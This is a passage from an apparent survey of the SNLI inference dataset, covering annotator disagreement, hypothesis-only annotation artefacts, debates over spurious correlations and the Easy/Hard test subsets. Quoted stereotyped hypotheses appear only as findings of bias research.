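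GPT's lead of 1.9 points over ESIM and SJRC's lead of 1.4 points over GPT are both well outside the margin. The best classifiers' lead over a single annotator is too, whether we use 87.7% or 89.0% for the annotator.

### A hundred labels for each disputed pair

Five votes may not be enough to find the majority view. In *What Can We Learn from Collective Human Opinions on Natural Language Inference Data?*, Nie, Zhou and Bansal (2020) collected 100 new labels for each of 1,514 SNLI development pairs whose gold label had only three of the five votes. Their dataset, ChaosNLI, also covers MultiNLI and a third corpus.

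Workers first had to pass a test of five easy pairs, which about 40% failed. The researchers then kept mixing in pairs on which more than 95% of earlier annotators had agreed, and blocked workers who got too many of them wrong. Even so, average accuracy on these easy pairs levelled off at about 92%. Inattention therefore probably explains some of the gap between one person's labels and the gold labels.

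The new majority differed from the gold label on 25.0% of the 1,514 pairs. One premise describes a woman wearing headphones on a bench, and the hypothesis is "A woman is listening to music". The original vote was 3–2 for entailment, but 93 of the 100 new annotators chose neutral. Another premise describes a person gliding under a huge parachute, and the hypothesis is that the person "is falling to safety". The original vote was 3–2 for entailment, and the new vote was a tie between entailment and neutral.

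The changed labels make up 3.8% of the development set. A classifier that always gave the new majority label could therefore score at most about 96% against the original labels, and less if relabelling would change other pairs too. To score higher, a classifier would have to predict the choices of a pair's five original annotators even where a larger group disagrees with them.

Some of the changes may instead come from a difference in instructions. SNLI's annotators judged whether two captions could fit the same photo. The condensed instructions that Nie and colleagues print mention only a "context" and a "statement", which could have led their annotators to assume less about the scene.

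**Entropy** measures how divided the annotators are:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the share of votes for label $i$. Entropy is 0 for a unanimous vote and 1.585 for an even split across three labels. The parachute pair has an entropy of 1, and the headphones pair has an entropy of 0.366 because its new vote was clear, even though it overturned the gold label. Entropy averaged 0.80 on the disputed pairs and 0.31 in a pilot study of 100 pairs on which all five original annotators had agreed.

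**Jensen-Shannon divergence** measures how far a model's probabilities $q$ are from the human shares $p$. It compares both with their average $m = (p+q)/2$:

$$\text{JS}(p,q) = \tfrac12\sum_i p_i\log_2\frac{p_i}{m_i} + \tfrac12\sum_i q_i\log_2\frac{q_i}{m_i}$$

For the parachute pair, $p$ is (0.5, 0.5, 0). If a model gives entailment 0.95 and neutral 0.05, $m$ is (0.725, 0.275, 0). The two sums are 0.163 and 0.247, so the divergence is 0.205. Nie and colleagues use the square root, called the Jensen-Shannon distance, which is 0.453 here. A model that gave both labels 0.5 would have a distance of 0.

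None of the several pretrained networks fine-tuned on SNLI and MultiNLI together came close to the human distribution of labels. The best average distance from it on the SNLI pairs was 0.220, compared with 0.383 for giving each label a probability of one third. A second group of 100 annotators labelled 200 of the pairs, and the distance between their distribution and that of the first 100 annotators was only 0.061. The second group therefore disagreed in much the same way as the first, which random mistakes alone would not explain.

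The second group's majority label matched the original gold label on only 77.5% of the pairs, little better than RoBERTa-large at 74.9%. Measured against the majority label of the first 100 annotators, the second group scored 94% and RoBERTa-large 78.7%. On disputed pairs, comparing against the original labels hides a gap of about 15 points between a large group of people and the classifier.

Classifiers also make more errors on pairs where people disagree. When Nie and colleagues grouped the SNLI and MultiNLI pairs by the entropy of their human labels, classifier accuracy fell from about 90% where people agreed most to about 50% where they agreed least.

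### Llama and Mistral models on the same pairs

These networks were trained on the original labels. In *Lost in Inference* (2024), Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues tested six larger language models without fine-tuning them: three sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 and three models from Mistral. They gave each model a few solved examples, then a new pair with lettered answers, and counted the letter to which the model assigned the highest probability as its choice.

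The models did poorly on SNLI without examples. One example helped a great deal, examples beyond the third or fourth added little, and the improvement levelled off at around ten. The best models reached 80 to 90% on some of the study's five inference tests, but none exceeded 70% on ANLI.

Models might do well because they saw the test during pretraining. To check this, Madaan and colleagues measured what share of each test example's tokens fell in eight-token sequences that also appeared in the pretraining text. They then compared accuracy on the full test with accuracy on the examples whose share was below various thresholds. Large parts of SNLI exceeded the low thresholds, probably because its captions are public, but removing those examples hardly changed accuracy.

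This is only indirect evidence about the released models. Madaan and colleagues ran the check on two models, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, that they had trained from scratch on their own mix of text. The smaller one never scored above chance on SNLI, so it had no high score for contamination to explain. The larger one is better evidence, but it was not necessarily pretrained on the same text as Llama 3.1 405B.

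On ChaosNLI's SNLI pairs, the six models scored as follows:

| Model | Original labels | Majority of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.3% | 55.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 60.4% | 58.5% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 64.6% | 67.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 49.5% | 48.2% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 63.1% | 64.3% |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 64.9% | 67.8% |

Llama 405B scored higher with the new labels on all three parts of ChaosNLI, so Madaan and colleagues suggest that it may have learned more of the majority view. On SNLI the gain is 2.7 points, or about 41 pairs, which is barely more than chance could produce, and the 70B model scored lower with the new labels. All six models score below RoBERTa-large on both sets of labels, probably again because fine-tuning teaches a network how the annotators usually decide.

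Llama 405B was nearly always right where people agreed, and its accuracy fell as their disagreement, measured by entropy, rose. Madaan and colleagues also read 40 of its errors on MultiNLI and found that each left at least some room for interpretation.

Larger models came closer to the human distribution, although Nie and colleagues had found no such benefit from size. All six models were still much further from it than a second group of people was. Madaan and colleagues report lower values than the earlier study, but the two sets of values may not be comparable. Madaan and colleagues call their measure a divergence, while Nie and colleagues used the square root of the divergence, so a distance of 0.22 corresponds to a divergence of about 0.05.

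### Mistakes and different readings

Disagreement can come from the sentences, the instructions or the annotators. In *From Disagreement to Understanding*, Jayaweera and Dorr (2025) give the example of "John likes Mary" and "John doesn't know Mary". Most readers would see a contradiction, but the pair is neutral if Mary is a celebrity John admires from afar. Jayaweera and Dorr want researchers to treat such ambiguity as information, but acknowledge that no established method separates it from the other causes of disagreement.

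One way to find labeling errors is to ask annotators later whether they still stand by their answers. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) had four people label 500 of ChaosNLI's MultiNLI pairs and give a reason for each label. At least a month later, the same people judged all the labels and reasons without being told who had written them. A label counted as an error if everyone who had given it now rejected their own reasons for it.

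In one pair, the premise says that newspaper inserts might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents per piece", and the hypothesis is that they can cost as much as $5. The annotators had used all three labels, but only neutral remained, because the premise gives no upper limit. Counting the different labels within each pair, the total for the whole dataset fell from 878 to 749, so about 15% were errors. That left an average of 1.50 labels per pair, which suggests that much of the disagreement was genuine.

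The 15% is a rough estimate even for these pairs. The annotators read one another's reasons before deciding, so some may have given up a defensible opinion. In the newspaper example, two people accepted the argument for contradiction that the person who wrote it had rejected. The rate for SNLI may also differ, because the study used disputed MultiNLI pairs.

Annotators also differ in their habits. Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Agree, Disagree, Explain*, found that one of these four people chose neutral for 44% of their labels and another for nearly 60%. Some annotators gave similar reasons but chose different labels. For example, two annotators both noted that the premise didn't mention something, but one chose neutral and the other contradiction. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) uses the repeated judgments to estimate the difficulty of each pair separately from lasting differences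 between annotators.

Logical vocabulary seems to explain little of the disagreement. "Some dogs bark" entails "Some animals bark", but "No dogs bark" doesn't entail "No animals bark", so words like "no", "few" and "most" could divide annotators. Choi (2026), in *How Much Human Label Variation Does Formal Semantic Structure Explain?*, used a program to find such words in ChaosNLI's SNLI and MultiNLI hypotheses. Grouping the hypotheses this way accounted for only 3.3 to 3.6% of the variance in label entropy. Annotators disagreed slightly more on hypotheses with these words, but the program's errors could explain most of that difference. Too few SNLI hypotheses contained them to test SNLI separately.

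The most direct recent evidence on SNLI is VariNLI-VE, the dataset that Riedler and colleagues built from 225 originally neutral pairs. Five of their 21 annotators judged each pair, first with the caption and later with the photo, and rated their confidence from 1 to 6:

| Vote | Pairs with caption | Mean confidence with caption | Pairs with photo |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–0 | 105 | 5.39 | 92 |
| 4–1 | 68 | 4.94 | 68 |
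| 3–2 | 39 | 4.67 | 46 |
| 3–1–1 | 9 | 4.82 | 11 |
| 2–2–1 | 4 | 4.75 | 8 |

Given the caption, people voted unanimously on only 105 of the 225 pairs, and the majority chose entailment for 31 of the pairs. Annotators were fairly confident even when they disagreed, so many of the split votes were probably not guesses. Seeing the photo did not clearly reduce disagreement. These rates may not hold for SNLI's neutral pairs in general because of how Riedler and colleagues selected the pairs. Most of the annotators were also not native English speakers.

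These votes also show how easy it can be to beat a single annotator. One annotator matches the majority on 85% of the 221 caption pairs that have a majority label, calculated the same way as the 89.0% figure. Two models that can read both text and images scored 91.4% on the same pairs without any solved examples, but a program that always answered "neutral" could have scored as much as 86%.

### What "above human level" can claim

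A classifier with 93% accuracy matches the majority vote of five annotators more often than an individual annotator does. It also does about as well as the people who wrote the hypotheses, whose labels match the gold label on 91.2% of all validated pairs, or 93.1% of the pairs that have a gold label.

It doesn't follow that the classifier understands captions better than people do. A new group of five people would probably score about as well, and on disputed pairs a large group predicts the wider majority view much better than RoBERTa-large does. An advantage on SNLI also may not carry over to other text. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (2026) acknowledges that fine-tuned models generally reach human level on new pairs from the same corpus, but finds them well behind people on inferences requiring knowledge from many specialised fields.

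The comparison also assumes that the classifier, like the annotators, judges each hypothesis against its premise.

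## Clues to the label in the hypothesis alone

In 2018, three groups of researchers independently found that a simple program can guess the label of an SNLI pair from the hypothesis alone about two times in three. The hypothesis should not be enough to label a pair, because a sentence such as "A man is sleeping" follows from some premises, contradicts others and is neutral towards the rest.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used the term "annotation artefacts" for the patterns that make it possible to predict the label from the hypothesis alone. They suspected that the framing of the writing task had led workers into similar habits, which left traces in the sentences. An artefact in this sense is a property of the data whether or not any classifier uses it, so finding one doesn't show how a particular classifier arrives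 at its answers.

Artefacts are also easy to miss. "A man is sleeping" is an ordinary false caption for a picture of a man on a bicycle, and only a count over thousands of pairs shows how many workers wrote something similar. Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019), in *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, point out that people judge examples one at a time, while a model learns whatever patterns recur across all of them.

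### Classifiers that never see the premise

Gururangan and colleagues trained fastText, an off-the-shelf classifier, on SNLI's hypotheses and labels without the premises. FastText treats a text as an unordered collection of words and pairs of neighbouring words. It scored 67.0% on the test set, where always choosing entailment, the most common label, scores 34.3%. A linear classifier and a version of decomposable attention without the premise gave similar results. Bowman, one of the researchers, had searched for such patterns two years earlier and found nothing significant.

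Tsuchiya (2018), in *Performance Impact Caused by Hidden Bias of Training Data*, got 63.3% with an even simpler method, Naive Bayes, which chooses the label

$$\hat{y} = \underset{y}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; P(y)\prod_i P(x_i \mid y)$$

Here $P(y)$ is how common label $y$ is, and $P(x_i \mid y)$ is how common word $x_i$ is in hypotheses with that label. The method multiplies these numbers as if the words were independent. It correctly labelled 68% of the entailments, 61% of the neutral pairs and 61% of the contradictions, so the clues are not confined to one label.

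The third group started from InferSent. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, kept its encoder for the hypothesis, removed the one for the premise and scored 69.0%. They repeated the test on nine other inference datasets and beat the commonest label on six of the ten. Some of the results were:

| Dataset | Where the hypotheses came from | Hypothesis only | Commonest label |
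|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | people wrote them | 69.0% | 34.3% |
| MultiNLI (development set) | people wrote them | 55.5% | 35.5% |
| SPR | templates such as "X was sentient" | 86.6% | 65.4% |
| SICK | rules applied to captions | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| MPE | simplified photo captions | 42.4% | 42.4% |

The gain is largest on SNLI, and the score rose by more than half only on the two datasets with hypotheses that people wrote for the task. But SPR shows that templates can also introduce clues to the label.

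A classifier could score 67% even if only about half of the hypotheses contained a clue to the label. If it could read the label with certainty from that half and guessed blindly among the three labels on the rest, it would also get about a third of the rest right. Real clues vary in strength, so this is a rough estimate, but half is probably closer than two thirds to the share of hypotheses that contain a clue.

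The results also help explain how the 2015 linear classifier reached 78.2% accuracy. Judging by fastText, which uses much the same information, the linear classifier would have reached about 67% using only its features from the hypothesis.

### Measuring how strongly a word predicts a label

To find the words responsible, Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would if they were unrelated:

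$$\text{PMI}(w, l) = \log_2 \frac{p(w, l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}$$

In a sample of 133,629 SNLI training pairs, Proebsting and Poliak counted the word "sleeping" 1,747 times in the hypotheses, with the label contradiction in 84% of cases. That is about 1,467 times. Contradictions make up a third of the corpus, so if the word had nothing to do with the label, we would expect only about 582. The PMI is then

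$$\log_2 \frac{1{,}467/133{,}629}{(1{,}747/133{,}629)\times(1/3)} = \log_2 2.52 = 1.33$$

A PMI of 0 means that the label is equally likely whether or not the word is present. With three equally common labels, the highest possible PMI is $\log_2 3$, or about 1.58, which a word reaches when it occurs with only one label.

A word that occurs only once in the corpus always has the maximum PMI of 1.58, although a single occurrence is no evidence of a pattern. Gururangan and colleagues therefore added 100 to every count before calculating PMI. This correction lowers the PMI of a word seen once to about 0.01, but that of "sleeping" only to about 1.20.

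Because SNLI's labels are balanced, ranking words by uncorrected PMI is the same as ranking them by the share of their occurrences that have a given label. Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, list these shares for words and for longer patterns, which can have gaps. All of those below occur in at least 500 training hypotheses:

| Label | Single words | Longer patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment | outdoors (78.8%), sport (75.1%), instrument (74.4%), animal (68.5%) | in this picture (96.4%), A human (96.4%) |
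| Neutral | vacation (91.0%), winning (89.9%), favorite (88.7%) | tall human (99.7%), A sad (95.6%), the first (88.6%) |
| Contradiction | Nobody (99.7%), No (95.8%), cats (93.4%), naked (88.7%) | dog … sleeping (97.5%), in … bed (94.2%), at home (93.5%) |

A classifier that used only predictive single words scored 60.2%, and one that used the longer patterns scored 64.4%, not far below fastText.

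No small group of words accounts for these scores. Even "sleeping" appears in only about 3% of contradictions. When Proebsting and Poliak restricted a Naive Bayes classifier to the ten most informative words, it was barely more accurate on SNLI than always guessing the most common label. fastText uses many clues that are each weak or rare, which is probably why Bowman's search for templates missed the problem.

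### How the writers produced the patterns

Most of the words make sense as quick ways to complete the task. To write something definitely true, a worker can use less specific wording, such as calling a guitar an "instrument" or describing three people as "at least" two. To write something that might be true, the worker need only add a detail that the caption neither confirms nor rules out. The detail can be a modifier such as "tall" or "sad", a superlative such as "favorite", or a reason or purpose, such as a woman selling bamboo sticks "to help provide for her family".

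Writers also had shortcuts for producing contradictions. Flickr captions mostly describe people doing things, and Poliak and colleagues note that a writer can contradict almost any activity by saying that the person is asleep. Similarly, "naked" contradicts any description of clothes, and "nobody" contradicts any description of people. Cats are common in contradictions because so many of the photographs show dogs, which writers could change to cats.

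The length of a hypothesis is another clue to its label. According to Gururangan and colleagues, the median neutral hypothesis has 9 tokens, while 60% of entailments have 7 or fewer. About half of the hypotheses with 12 or more tokens are neutral, and about half of those with 5 or fewer are entailments. This fits the habit of adding details to write neutral hypotheses and leaving them out to write entailments. In 8.8% of entailments, every word of the hypothesis occurs in the premise, compared with 0.2% of the other pairs.

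Several habits also match the example that every worker saw, in which two dogs run through a field. The entailed sentence, "There are animals outdoors", contains two of the words most typical of entailment and leaves out the number of dogs. The neutral one adds a purpose ("to catch a stick"), and the contradictory one puts the pets on a couch. In Proebsting and Poliak's sample, 81% of the hypotheses with "couch" are contradictions. Gururangan and colleagues think the example likely primed the workers.

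The match alone doesn't prove this, because "outdoors" would be a natural general word for Flickr photographs whatever the example, and nobody seems to have repeated the collection with a different one. But Proebsting and Poliak came close to testing it when they gave nearly the same instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. In Llama's hypotheses, "catch" became a sign of the neutral label, as in the sentence about the puppies and the stick. Mistral began so many entailments with "There" that 99% of its hypotheses with that word were labeled entailment.

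Labels could be predicted from the hypothesis alone far more often for machine-written hypotheses than for human ones. BERT, trained without premises, scored between 86 and 96% on the machine-written hypotheses and 72% on SNLI. Ten words were enough for over 60% accuracy. The models often repeated the same contradictions, and GPT-4 used "swimming in a pool" more than 10,000 times. A BERT classifier trained only on SNLI's hypotheses scored 88% on GPT-4's, higher than on SNLI itself, so people and GPT-4 must have left many of the same clues. Shared instructions would explain this, as would GPT-4 having been trained on SNLI during pretraining, although its hypotheses have few words in common with the originals for the same premises.

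Some patterns don't come from the instructions. The phrase "tall human", which few people would use to describe someone in a photograph, occurs at least 500 times and is almost always neutral, while hypotheses containing "A human" are nearly all entailments. These patterns look like the habits of one very productive worker, or a few. *Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) argues that hiring more writers for a corpus tends to cancel out personal habits but does nothing about habits that all the writers share, such as those they pick up from a common example.

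### Stereotypes in the written hypotheses

A year before the hypothesis-only results, Rudinger, May and Van Durme (2017), in *Social Bias in Elicited Natural Language Inferences*, had also used PMI on SNLI, but to study what workers added when a caption mentioned, say, women. They measured the association between words in the premise and words in the hypothesis. The workers had only the caption, so anything they added to it came from their own assumptions.

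In neutral pairs, the words most strongly associated with "women" in the premise included "actresses", "gossip" and "husbands". For "men" they included "supervisors", "thieves" and "engineers". Words associated with "girls" referred to slumber parties and cheerleading. Some individual sentences are much worse. Asked for a statement that might be true of a caption about Muslim worshippers marching towards Mecca, one worker wrote that they were terrorists. Asked for a statement that was definitely false of a caption about an African American man looking at butchered meat, another wrote that a black man was in jail.

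The gender stereotypes seemed strongest under the neutral label. Rudinger and colleagues suggest this is because workers asked to write something that might be true have little to go on except what seems typical. Under entailment, many of the associated words were just other words for the same people, such as "ladies" and "females". Associations with race and nationality were weaker, partly because workers often made contradictions by swapping one nationality for another.

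Rudinger and colleagues published only some of their word lists, chosen because they showed harmful stereotypes, so their study shows that such associations exist in SNLI but not how common they are. A stereotype also doesn't necessarily reveal the label from the hypothesis alone, because it connects the hypothesis with the premise. Like "sleeping" and "tall", stereotypes come from what writers think of first. Proebsting and Poliak found similar gender stereotypes in the hypotheses that language models wrote.

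### Whether a predictive word is a flaw

The word "animal" in a hypothesis predicts entailment (68.5%), and the example in the instructions probably made it more common. Anyone who infers "An animal is running" from "A dog is running" is still right, and Gururangan and colleagues use this word to illustrate that an artefact doesn't make any particular label wrong. The fault is in the sample, which contains too many entailments of this kind and too few hypotheses with "animal" that are neutral or false.

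Clues in the hypothesis can also suggest the wrong label. One SNLI premise describes a bare-chested man fitting his head and arm into a toilet seat, and the hypothesis has "a gentleman with no chest hair" wrangling his way through it. Liu and colleagues list this pair as difficult because "no" usually indicates contradiction and "his way" usually indicates neutral, while the gold label is entailment. The gold label is doubtful, since a man without a shirt may still have chest hair, and neutral is arguably the better answer.

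Some clues come from facts about the world rather than from the people who wrote the hypotheses. In SPR, a classifier without the premise can label "Experts were sentient" true and "The campaign was sentient" false, because experts are people and campaigns are not. Poliak and colleagues regard this as a different category of bias. They do not call it strictly wrong, but they consider pairs that require the premise a more interesting test of inference.

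**Every predictive word is spurious.** Gardner and colleagues reject such distinctions. A correlation is usually called spurious if it helps on one dataset but is no real guide to the answer, and they hold that in a test of language understanding this applies to every correlation between a single word and a label. Their main example is the word "amazing" in film reviews. Most reviews that contain it are favourable, but a competent reader knows that it can follow "far from" or be sarcastic, and so doesn't judge by the word alone. They define a competency problem as a task in which no single feature $x_i$ carries any information about the label $y$. With three labels, this means

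$$p(y \mid x_i) = \tfrac{1}{3} \quad \text{for every word } x_i \text{ and label } y$$

They then show how a preference on the writers' part breaks this condition. Imagine a task with two labels, in which a writer thinks of sentences at random but discards a share $r$ of those that combine a certain word with the second label. For every sentence with the word and the first label, $1-r$ sentences with the second label remain, so

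$$p(\text{first label} \mid \text{word}) = \frac{1}{1 + (1-r)} = \frac{1}{2-r}$$

If the writer discards half of these sentences, two thirds of the remaining sentences that contain the word have the first label. Collecting more data in the same way does not change this share, but it makes the imbalance easier to detect.

For detecting it, they propose a statistical test. If a word occurs $n$ times and a share $\hat{p}$ of its occurrences have a given label, then

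$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - \tfrac13}{\sqrt{\tfrac13 \cdot \tfrac23 \,/\, n}}$$

After a strict correction for testing 28,000 words, $z$ must exceed about 5. On the counts above, "sleeping" has a $z$ of about 45. But a very common word can also pass this threshold with only a slight imbalance. A word that occurs 50,000 times and has the neutral label in 36% of cases has a PMI of only 0.11 but a $z$ of about 12.6. Gardner and colleagues found many such words in SNLI. The words "for" and "to", which often introduce a purpose, have the highest values for neutral.

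**Balance is rare in ordinary language.** In *Informativeness and Invariance*, Eisenstein (2022) objects that words correlate with labels in almost any realistic text, even when nobody has done anything we could reasonably call biased. Suppose reviewers can praise a dish by saying that it "was delicious" or "wasn't disappointing", and criticise it by saying that it "wasn't delicious" or "was disappointing". "Delicious" carries no information about the label only if people write "wasn't delicious" as often as "was delicious". "Wasn't" carries none only if it is equally common in praise and criticism. Both conditions hold only if reviewers use all four phrases equally often, which no real group of reviewers would do.

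Eisenstein prefers to ask what happens when we change a word. In "the pizza was amazing", both "pizza" and "amazing" may correlate with praise. Replacing "pizza" with "movie" leaves the sentence favourable, but replacing "amazing" with "greasy" does not. On this view, a word is a spurious clue only if it correlates with the label and changing it leaves the label the same. Judging the second condition requires knowledge of the subject as well as word counts.

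Some clues are necessary. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, define two probabilities. The probability of necessity is how likely the label is to change if we replace the word with another that fits. The probability of sufficiency is how likely the label is to appear if we add the word to an example that has neither the word nor the label. The director's name in a film review is low on both. In their inference example, a premise about a sum that grows over time contradicts "The differential will not grow". The contradiction disappears without "not", so the word is necessary here and even an ideal reader has to rely on it. It is not sufficient, because many sentences with "not" contradict nothing.

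Most of SNLI's known clues seem to be of this necessary kind. If the premise is about a dog on a sofa and the hypothesis is about a cat on a sofa, the word "cat" makes the pair a contradiction. But deleting a phrase like "in this picture" would hardly ever change the label, even though 96.4% of the hypotheses that contain it are entailments. A word can also be both kinds of clue. Joshi and colleagues note that "not" predicts contradiction partly because of what it means and partly because workers liked to negate the premise.

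**Balancing single words is not enough.** Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, attack the standard from two sides. They first show that it is too weak, with a training set of four phrases:

| Phrase | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | positive |
| very bad | negative |
| not good | negative |
| not bad | positive |

Each word occurs once with each label, so no single word predicts the label. But a program can still memorise that "very good" is positive, and it will then misjudge "not very good". Removing this clue means balancing pairs of words, then triples, then longer combinations. Once every combination is balanced up to the length of the longest text, a program can learn nothing from the data.

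They also argue that some of these correlations are worth learning. People are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader who knows nothing else about the situation should assume that they are. SNLI involves similar default assumptions, such as that someone making a snow angel is outdoors. A corpus that balanced out all such assumptions would no longer test whether a program makes them.

The objections to the word "spurious" are convincing, but they don't answer Gardner and colleagues' main concern. Gardner and colleagues grant that a program built to sort film reviews should use "amazing", and object to the correlation only when the purpose is to measure understanding. A classifier that labels "The man is sleeping" correctly might have compared it with the premise or might have relied on the last word, and we can't tell which from its accuracy, whether or not the clue is a necessary one.

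### Why a failed test does not clear a dataset

A hypothesis-only classifier that scores well proves that a dataset contains clues, but a dataset can still contain clues when the classifier fails on it. Nor do the pairs it gets wrong, which make up the Hard subset of SNLI, necessarily require real inference. Feng and colleagues constructed two datasets to show this.

For the first, they made three copies of every SNLI pair, one for each label, and replaced the premise with the name of the label. The hypothesis "Animals are outdoors" therefore appears with the premises "Entailment", "Neutral" and "Contradiction". A classifier given only the hypothesis gets the same sentence with three different labels, so it can't do better than chance. A classifier given the premise too can score 100% by copying it, without making any inference.

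A classifier that saw only the premise would expose this trick, so the second dataset hides the label from both. Each premise gets one of the code words A, C and E, and each hypothesis gets B, D or F. The label depends on the combination:

| | B in hypothesis | D in hypothesis | F in hypothesis |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A in premise** | entailment | neutral | contradiction |
| **C in premise** | contradiction | entailment | neutral |
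| **E in premise** | neutral | contradiction | entailment |

Every row and every column contains each label once, so neither code word reveals anything by itself. Together they determine the label completely.

SICK may be a natural case of the same thing. Negative words alone had been enough to find most of its contradictions, yet the classifiers of Tsuchiya and of Poliak and colleagues gained nothing from SICK's hypotheses, and Tsuchiya concluded that the corpus lacks SNLI's hidden bias. More than half of SICK's pairs are neutral and contradictions are rare, so a clue to contradiction may not be strong enough to change a classifier's guess from "neutral" unless it is combined with another clue, such as how many words the two sentences share.

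Feng and colleagues also looked for clues of this kind in SNLI itself. A BERT classifier given only the hypothesis scored 70.1%. Adding the last noun of the premise raised accuracy to 74.6%, a gain equal to 15% of the pairs that the hypothesis-only version had got wrong. The same kind of classifier scored 88.3% with the whole premise.

In one of the pairs gained, the premise describes a boy smiling at the camera and the hypothesis is "The young boy is crying". The classifier was given only the word "camera" from the premise and correctly chose contradiction. Feng and colleagues call this an artefact because a person wouldn't think that "camera" contradicts a crying boy. The word alone doesn't, but people usually smile in photographs, so the guess is also sensible, much like the 2015 classifier's assumption that a person pictured with a banana is eating it. The guess still relies on what such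 photographs tend to show, because the classifier didn't have the premise's description of the boy.

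## Whether trained classifiers depend on the clues

Many researchers have concluded from the clues in SNLI's hypotheses that the accuracy of full classifiers, which receive both sentences, overstates how much inference they do. The argument has three steps:

1. The clues in the hypothesis are enough to get 67% of the test pairs right.
2. Training rewards a classifier for using anything that predicts the label, so a full classifier learns the clues too.
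3. Part of its accuracy therefore comes from the clues and not from comparing the two sentences.

The second step needs evidence about the classifiers themselves. The premise and hypothesis together predict the label better than the hypothesis alone, so training also rewards a classifier for comparing them. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, imagine a person who learns a task from examples that contain giveaways. The person has to rely on the giveaways if we hide the rest of each example, but may still learn to do the task properly when shown the whole example.

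### The Easy and Hard subsets

Gururangan and colleagues used their 67% classifier, fastText, to split the test set. The pairs it labelled correctly form the Easy subset, and the pairs it got wrong form the Hard subset, which the Stanford NLP Group now offers for download alongside the corpus. They then trained three classifiers that compare the sentences word by word on the ordinary training set and scored them on each part:

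| Classifier | Full test set | Hard | Easy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable attention | 84.7% | 69.4% | 92.4% |
| ESIM | 85.8% | 71.3% | 92.6% |
| DIIN | 86.5% | 72.7% | 93.4% |

Since 67% of the pairs are Easy, the full score is a weighted average:

$$\text{full} = 0.67 \times \text{Easy} + 0.33 \times \text{Hard}$$

For DIIN this gives 62.6 + 24.0 = 86.6, which matches the reported score apart from rounding. Its errors, calculated the same way, come to 4.4 points from Easy pairs and 9.0 from Hard pairs, so the Hard pairs account for two thirds of the errors although they are only a third of the test set.

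Gururangan and colleagues conclude that the classifiers owe most of their success to the Easy pairs and rely heavily on artefacts. DIIN does get 72% of its correct answers from Easy pairs, but that is not much more than the 67% it would get from them if it did equally well on both subsets. Whether the classifiers rely heavily on artefacts depends on what causes the gap of about 20 points in accuracy between the subsets.

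The fastText classifier gets every Easy pair right and every Hard pair wrong, by definition, so the three classifiers are clearly not copies of it. But another hypothesis-only classifier might get some Hard pairs right. *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2020) reports that RoBERTa scores 72.0% on the development set without the premise. Assuming the test set is similar, if this classifier gets every Easy pair right, it must also get about 15% of the Hard pairs right. If it gets only nine tenths of the Easy pairs right, it must get about 35% of the Hard ones. Both figures are far below 70%, so even the 2016 and 2017 classifiers must use the premise on many of the pairs where fastText's clues fail.

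### Why Hard pairs may be hard for other reasons

Wrong gold labels tend to end up in the Hard subset, because a sensible guess from the hypothesis usually won't match a wrong label. If, to use invented figures, 500 of 10,000 gold labels were wrong and fastText happened to match 100 of them, the other 400 would make up 12% of the 3,300 Hard pairs, while only 1.5% of the Easy pairs would have wrong labels. A perfect reader would then score 88% on Hard pairs and 98.5% on Easy ones. The pair about the man in the toilet seat with "no chest hair" may be a real example, since its gold label is doubtful.

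The Hard subset also contains clues. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction with the word "no" leaves only neutral and entailed hypotheses with that word, which makes it a clue against contradiction. In many Hard pairs the usual clues point to the wrong label, so a classifier that gives them even a little weight will lose accuracy there. That loss exaggerates how much the classifier depends on the clues overall.

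Le Bras and colleagues provide some evidence on how people fare with such pairs. Their method, AFLite, filters a dataset without anyone having to specify the clues. It represents each sentence pair by a vector from a network trained on a tenth of the data, then repeats three steps:

1. Split the pairs at random many times. Each time, train a simple linear classifier on one part and let it predict the labels of the other.
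2. Give each pair a predictability score, the share of these predictions that were right.
3. Remove the pairs with the highest scores, provided that they exceed a threshold.

The filtering stops when too few pairs exceed the threshold or the dataset reaches a minimum size. The next table shows accuracies on the development pairs before and after filtering with vectors from either ESIM or RoBERTa. The human figures come from the five labels that the original annotators gave each pair.

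| | All pairs | Filtered with ESIM | Filtered with RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 78.9% | 62.6% |
| RoBERTa, hypothesis only | 72.0% | 53.6% | 48.5% |
| People | 88.1% | 82.3% | 77.8% |

The strictest filter left only 92,000 of the 550,000 training pairs. RoBERTa still scored 88.3% when trained on a random sample of that size, so the smaller training set explains little of its 30-point drop.

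Human accuracy fell by 10.3 points, although people had not learned clues from half a million training pairs. The pairs left after filtering must therefore be harder or have less reliable labels, and Le Bras and colleagues acknowledge that AFLite may remove genuinely easy examples. RoBERTa's much larger drop is weaker evidence of dependence on clues than it appears, because this filter removed the pairs that were easiest to classify from RoBERTa's own vectors, whether a clue or a straightforward inference made them easy. Filtering with ESIM's vectors gives a fairer comparison, in which RoBERTa went from 4.5 points ahead of people to 3.4 points behind.

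AFLite may still be useful for training. Le Bras and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 182,000 SNLI pairs that a milder filter had kept, then fine-tuned it on the deliberately difficult pairs of ANLI. The model scored 65.1% on ANLI's first round, compared with 58.5% for a model first trained on all of SNLI. The gains on the second and third rounds were smaller, at 0.8 and 2.7 points.

### BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-4o on Hard pairs

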